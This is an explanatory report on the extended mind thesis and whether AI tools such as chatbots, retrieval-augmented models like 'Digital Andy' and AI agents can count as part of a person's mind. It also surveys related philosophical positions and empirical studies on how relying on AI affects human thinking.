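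The Australian philosopher Kim Sterelny has also pointed out that many of our tools, unlike the contents of our heads, are in shared spaces, where other people can use them, alter them, or plant false information in them. Someone could send Otto to the wrong place by changing 53rd Street to 51st in his notebook. Otto therefore has reason to check what he reads, but Clark's conditions require him to accept it more or less automatically. So the more he checks, the less clearly the notebook counts as part of his mind.

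Other people can also interfere with biological memory, for example by asking leading questions, so the difference is one of degree. It also has little to do with whether a device is connected to the brain, since a stranger might find it easier to tamper with a wireless implant than with a diary in a locked drawer. Sterelny's point counts most against public resources such as maps and reference books, and least against a phone's private calendar, which only its owner uses.

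Fodor raises a puzzle about sharing. Suppose Inga asks Otto for directions and he looks them up in his notebook. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, and Otto is now part of a loop that belongs to Inga's mind, then the notebook is part of Inga's mind too, and she loses part of her mind if Otto loses it. Clark can reply that this case doesn't meet his conditions, because Inga doesn't routinely rely on Otto and may not automatically believe him. That reply would be harder to make about a couple who had relied on each other's memories for forty years.

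## How does Clark's later writing on AI relate to the essay?

In "Out of Our Brains", Clark said that cognitive prosthetics were multiplying in a "Cambrian explosion" and expected them to fit the brain better over time. He named no software, although he had been much more specific ten years earlier.

In 2000 the website Edge asked its contributors for the most important unreported story. In *That the Human Mind is Less and Less In the Head*, Clark (2000) answered that brains were making the world smarter so that they could be "dumb in peace". He predicted that software agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, would soon develop alongside a particular person and count as part of that person. It would then be "strictly false" to say that the person used them, just as it is false to say that people use the parts of their own brains.

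Clark gave his reasons at more length in *Natural Born Cyborgs?* (December 2000). People have always adapted to their tools, but he thought that once the tools also adapt to the people, the line between tool and user becomes "flimsy indeed". He added that brains are good at recognising patterns and bad at long chains of logic, so the most useful tools do what brains do badly. For example, we multiply 667 by 999 on paper because paper turns one hard problem into a series of easy ones. This argument differs from the essay's alien test because it relies on the outside part being unlike the brain.

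The essay continues an argument that Clark made in full in his book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003). In a passage quoted in First Things, Clark writes that the "biological skinbag" has never confined the human mind, and he lists "coevolving software agents" among the things now extending the mind further. A reviewer for Metapsychology called the book "half a great book". The reviewer admired Clark's answer to the fear that such aids are alien additions to the brain, but thought he neglected the ethical problems, such as whether people who choose their company by phone will stop meeting anyone unlike themselves.

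By 2021 Clark had become more cautious about software. In an interview for Dropbox's *The Mind at Work* (2021), he predicted that personal AIs would "fall just short of becoming parts of my mind". He said he would be lost without his, but that it would not quite meet the conditions. He didn't say which condition it would fail. This is nearly the opposite of his prediction in 2000, though a remark on a company's blog carries less weight than a paper.

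### Does generative AI resemble a mind?

In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, an essay for Time magazine, Clark (2024) compared brains with large language models, AI systems trained on text to predict and produce text. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, runs on such a model. Clark relied on predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors. On this theory, brains and language models both learn to predict.

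But brains predict in order to act. Clark's brain has learned that if he treads on his cat's tail, he will next see a squirming cat and perhaps feel a scratch. He also usually sees his furniture when he sees his cat, but neither causes the other, and a creature can learn by acting which patterns are causal. A language model gets only what Clark calls a "verbal fossil trail" of people's actions. He thinks this trail still gives the model a real view of the world, because words describe patterns of every kind. But he thinks people understand a sentence about a scratched foot because their knowledge is anchored in things they have done.

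He found two other things missing. Many of our predictions are about our own bodies, as when we feel thirsty early enough to drink before we are in danger. These predictions matter to us because we die if they go badly wrong. We are also "knowing knowers", who think of ourselves as having beliefs and set up ways of testing them.

Clark wrote in January 2024 that the AIs had "no practical abilities to intervene on the world". That is no longer true. AI agents now write and run programs, and *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (Zhao, 2026) describes developers publishing "skills" that let such agents copy a colleague's way of communicating or a supervisor's way of mentoring. When a program fails, an agent can read the error messages and try again. Clark had asked whether future AIs might run experiments of this kind, and said that it would bring them closer to our own grip on the world. But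 he wanted a system to improve its model of the world by acting, and an agent may correct its next attempt without changing the underlying model. Developers also train models on the results of their attempts, which is closer to what he described. His point about bodies still holds, since an agent has no bodily needs that depend on its success. He did not think any of these gaps were "obviously off-limits" to later machines.

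None of this bears directly on the 2010 argument, because Clark thought a notepad could be part of someone's mind even though it cannot act or go hungry. If anything, it becomes odder to call an AI system part of someone's mind as the system comes to resemble a mind of its own.

Predictive processing fills a gap in the essay, where Clark writes that we should expect thinking to mix brain, body and surroundings but doesn't explain how a brain finds the right mixture. In *Extending the Predictive Mind*, he proposes that the brain chooses actions by predicting what would follow from each. Opening a notebook or picking up a phone would then be one more action the brain chooses when it predicts a better result. Defenders of embedded cognition could accept all of this as an explanation of why brains use things outside them.

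### Digital Andy

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether a language model can itself be extended. They built one that answers questions as Clark would and called it Digital Andy.

The team began with 58 of Clark's publications, including seven books. They removed the notes, reference lists and figures, which left 979,769 words, and divided the text into 7,931 paragraphs and, separately, into 1,086 longer sections. A program then turned each piece into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings got similar lists, and the team put everything in an online database.

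When someone types a question, an app turns it into numbers in the same way and finds the 20 closest paragraphs or the five closest sections. The app puts them in a prompt with the question and an instruction to use them, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 writes the answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, does not change the model. The model gets its information about Clark from the passages in the prompt, much as Otto gets the museum's address from his notebook.

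The team asked the model 20 questions, with and without the database. When asked "Who is Otto?", the model discussed the Germanic origins of the name without the database, but identified Otto as the man with the notebook when it had access. Only the version that searched paragraphs could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo. The test is more a demonstration than an experiment, because the team judged the answers informally and took only one per question.

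The resemblance to Otto suggests that the database is part of Digital Andy's memory. In *The Experience Machine* (2023), Clark had already applied the term "extended computing" to neural networks that use an external store of information, such as a map of the London Underground. But the paper raises two problems.

One came up by accident when the team switched off the database but told the model to impersonate Clark. The model often answered well, and it could now identify Otto, presumably because he appeared in its training data. So unlike Otto, the model seemed to have much of the information already. Smart and colleagues reply with a new version of Inga, who remembers the address but looks it up in a notebook anyway. They see no reason to treat her use of the notebook differently from Otto's, provided that the notebook is what guides her. The database did affect the answers, since without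 it the model failed to connect predictive processing to the "Dark Room Problem", the puzzle of why a creature that tries to avoid surprises doesn't just sit in a dark room.

They answer no because of the other problem, which is that the model never looks anything up itself. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, whereas the app searches the database, passes the results to the model and collects the answer. We could as easily say that the model is part of the app's extended system.

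This depends on what "Digital Andy" refers to. Early in the paper, the name refers to the model together with the retrieved passages, but in this argument it refers to the model alone. If it referred to the app, model and database together, Digital Andy would start its own searches, but the database would already be part of Digital Andy and so couldn't extend it.

The verdict is the lead author's, not Clark's. A footnote attributes it to the lead author and says that the authors disagree about how important this problem is. The paper lists Clark's contribution as reviewing, editing and feedback. The verdict also doesn't cover newer systems. The paper points out that some models, already including ChatGPT, decide when to search. It gives the example of GPT-3 answering 50000 when solving x + 40000 = 100000, and suggests that a model should use a calculator in such cases "just as we do". This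 applies Clark's 2000 argument about pen and paper to a machine. The paper leaves open whether a model that decides when to use tools has an extended mind.

### A phone note and a drafted argument

The 2010 essay is about people, so its argument applies most directly to someone who uses a chatbot. This report does not cover Clark's comment on that subject, *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (Nature Communications, May 2025).

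Suppose a woman keeps her dentist's address in a note on her phone and asks a chatbot to draft an argument against a road the council wants to build near her house. The essay's test is to imagine each job going on inside an alien's head. Storing an address there would probably count as memory. Composing an argument there would more clearly count as thinking, so the chatbot does better on the test than the note.

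The 1998 conditions give the opposite result. If she always has her phone and relies on the note, the note meets all four, since she wrote down the address herself and accepts it without question when she reads it. The chatbot may be just as easy to reach, but she has never seen its draft before. She can't have accepted or believed what it says before reading it, and she would be unwise to accept it automatically now.

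The two tests disagree because the conditions say when stored information counts as a belief, while the alien test is about processing. Clark and Chalmers also count a philosopher "who thinks best by writing" as a case of extended thinking, and they don't require her to believe each sentence in advance. So the strongest case for the chatbot is that it is part of how the woman thinks about the road. For that, they want a two-way interaction in which she and the chatbot jointly govern what she does. There is a good deal of interaction if she objects to the second point, cuts the fourth and asks for a reply to the council's traffic figures, but hardly any if she sends the draft to the council unread.

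The alien test has a weakness with chatbots that it didn't have with notepads, because it assumes that whatever goes on in the alien's head is the alien's own thinking. If a second creature lived in there and composed the arguments, we would surely say that the second creature did the thinking and the alien benefited from it. A chatbot that can argue either side of the case about the road seems more like that second creature than like a patch of neurons.

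Clark and Chalmers would not rule out counting a chatbot as part of a person's mind. They allowed that one partner in an "unusually interdependent couple" could hold some of the other's beliefs, and that a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about his favorite meals. They said this would take a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility, so whether a chatbot could play the same role depends partly on how far anyone should trust it.

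### Consulted or extended?

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not trust AI the way Otto trusts his notebook, because automatically accepting its output is the main way in which teams of people and AI go wrong. Someone who uses a language model well therefore cannot meet the classic conditions for an extended mind, and the model is "consulted, not extended".

This is a good argument against counting a chatbot's statements among its user's beliefs, but a weaker one against the claim about processing. The philosopher who thinks by writing crosses out much of what she writes, yet the writing can still be part of her thinking.

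Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think the older theory fails for a different reason. Its standard examples, such as notebooks, are passive, while generative AI contributes something of its own. They compare it to clay that shapes itself by anticipating the potter's hands. Their term "midtended" is meant to fall between "intended" and "extended". It applies when a system's contributions become part of what someone is intentionally making and the person keeps some sense of being its author. In their example, a conference speaker is trying to say that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing is too abstruse but can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it because it is the word she wanted.

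In Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's account, it matters how finely the human and machine contributions mix. They would call the woman's writing midtended if the software finishes her sentences as she types, but would call the exchange a conversation if she asks for a draft and gets a whole page back. The distinction is useful, and Clark's essay has nothing like it. But a sense of authorship is an unreliable guide because, as they concede, people may adopt a suggestion out of laziness or fear that their own standards are lower than the machine's.

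Others are readier to say that AI becomes part of us. Zhao argues that AI systems constantly around a person can go from modelling that person's thinking to constituting some of it, through "sustained causal coupling". The coupling-constitution objection applies to exactly this step, and more coupling of the same kind won't answer it. Noller (2025) calls language models "co-constitutive elements of extended human agency" and concludes that we should govern them as such, not as moral subjects in their own right. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, want AI treated as part of the self, so that making it safe means designing the person and the system together. They also warn of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over their judgment without thinking.

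A tool that is part of someone's mind may still be bad for it. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) uses the same family of theories to explain how a person and a chatbot can sustain a delusion together. A company can also change a chatbot overnight, which it can't do to a notebook. Oliveira (2025) adds "maintainability" to the usual conditions of trustworthiness, reliability and accessibility, which seems a sensible requirement for software that other people run.

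Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) makes a similar claim about AI without relying on the extended mind. It argues that even if an AI system only supports its user's reasoning from outside, those who disrupt the system owe a justification in proportion to what they cut off.

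### What relying on AI does to people

The extended mind also comes up in the popular argument about whether AI makes people stupid. Masley, in *The lump of cognition fallacy*, uses it to defend handing some thinking over to machines, and says this leaves us with more high-level thinking to do. *Outsourcing thinking* (2026) discusses Masley's post and finds it plausible that people lose skills they don't use, but considers it more useful to ask which uses of AI are better or worse. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note that before chatbots, people had the same worry about the internet.

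At the MIT Media Lab, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays over four months with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions, at frequencies that researchers associate with attention and complex thought.

Clark's drunk under the streetlamp is relevant here because electrodes on the scalp detect only brain activity. If ChatGPT did some of the work, we would expect the brain to do less, whether or not ChatGPT was part of the writer's mind, so the result doesn't show where the thinking took place. It does give some reason to worry about how these people would write if they lost access to ChatGPT, although the study divided only 54 people among three conditions.

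*The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* (Yan, Fang and Zou, 2026) describes a randomised study that compared students who had help from ChatGPT with students who had help from a human expert. The two groups' essays were about equally good, but the ChatGPT group did noticeably less to plan and monitor their own work. The researchers called this "metacognitive laziness".

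Yan and colleagues found a more positive result in a survey of 421 Chinese undergraduates. Students who used AI more also rated their own critical thinking higher, by about a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of use. Feedback literacy, the ability to understand, judge and act on what the AI says, accounted for about 72 percent of the association. The students answered every question at one sitting and rated themselves, so the survey can't show that AI improved anyone's thinking, and confident students may just use it more. Among the more reflective students, nearly all of the association depended on this ability to judge the AI's feedback, whereas Otto never judges what he reads in his notebook.
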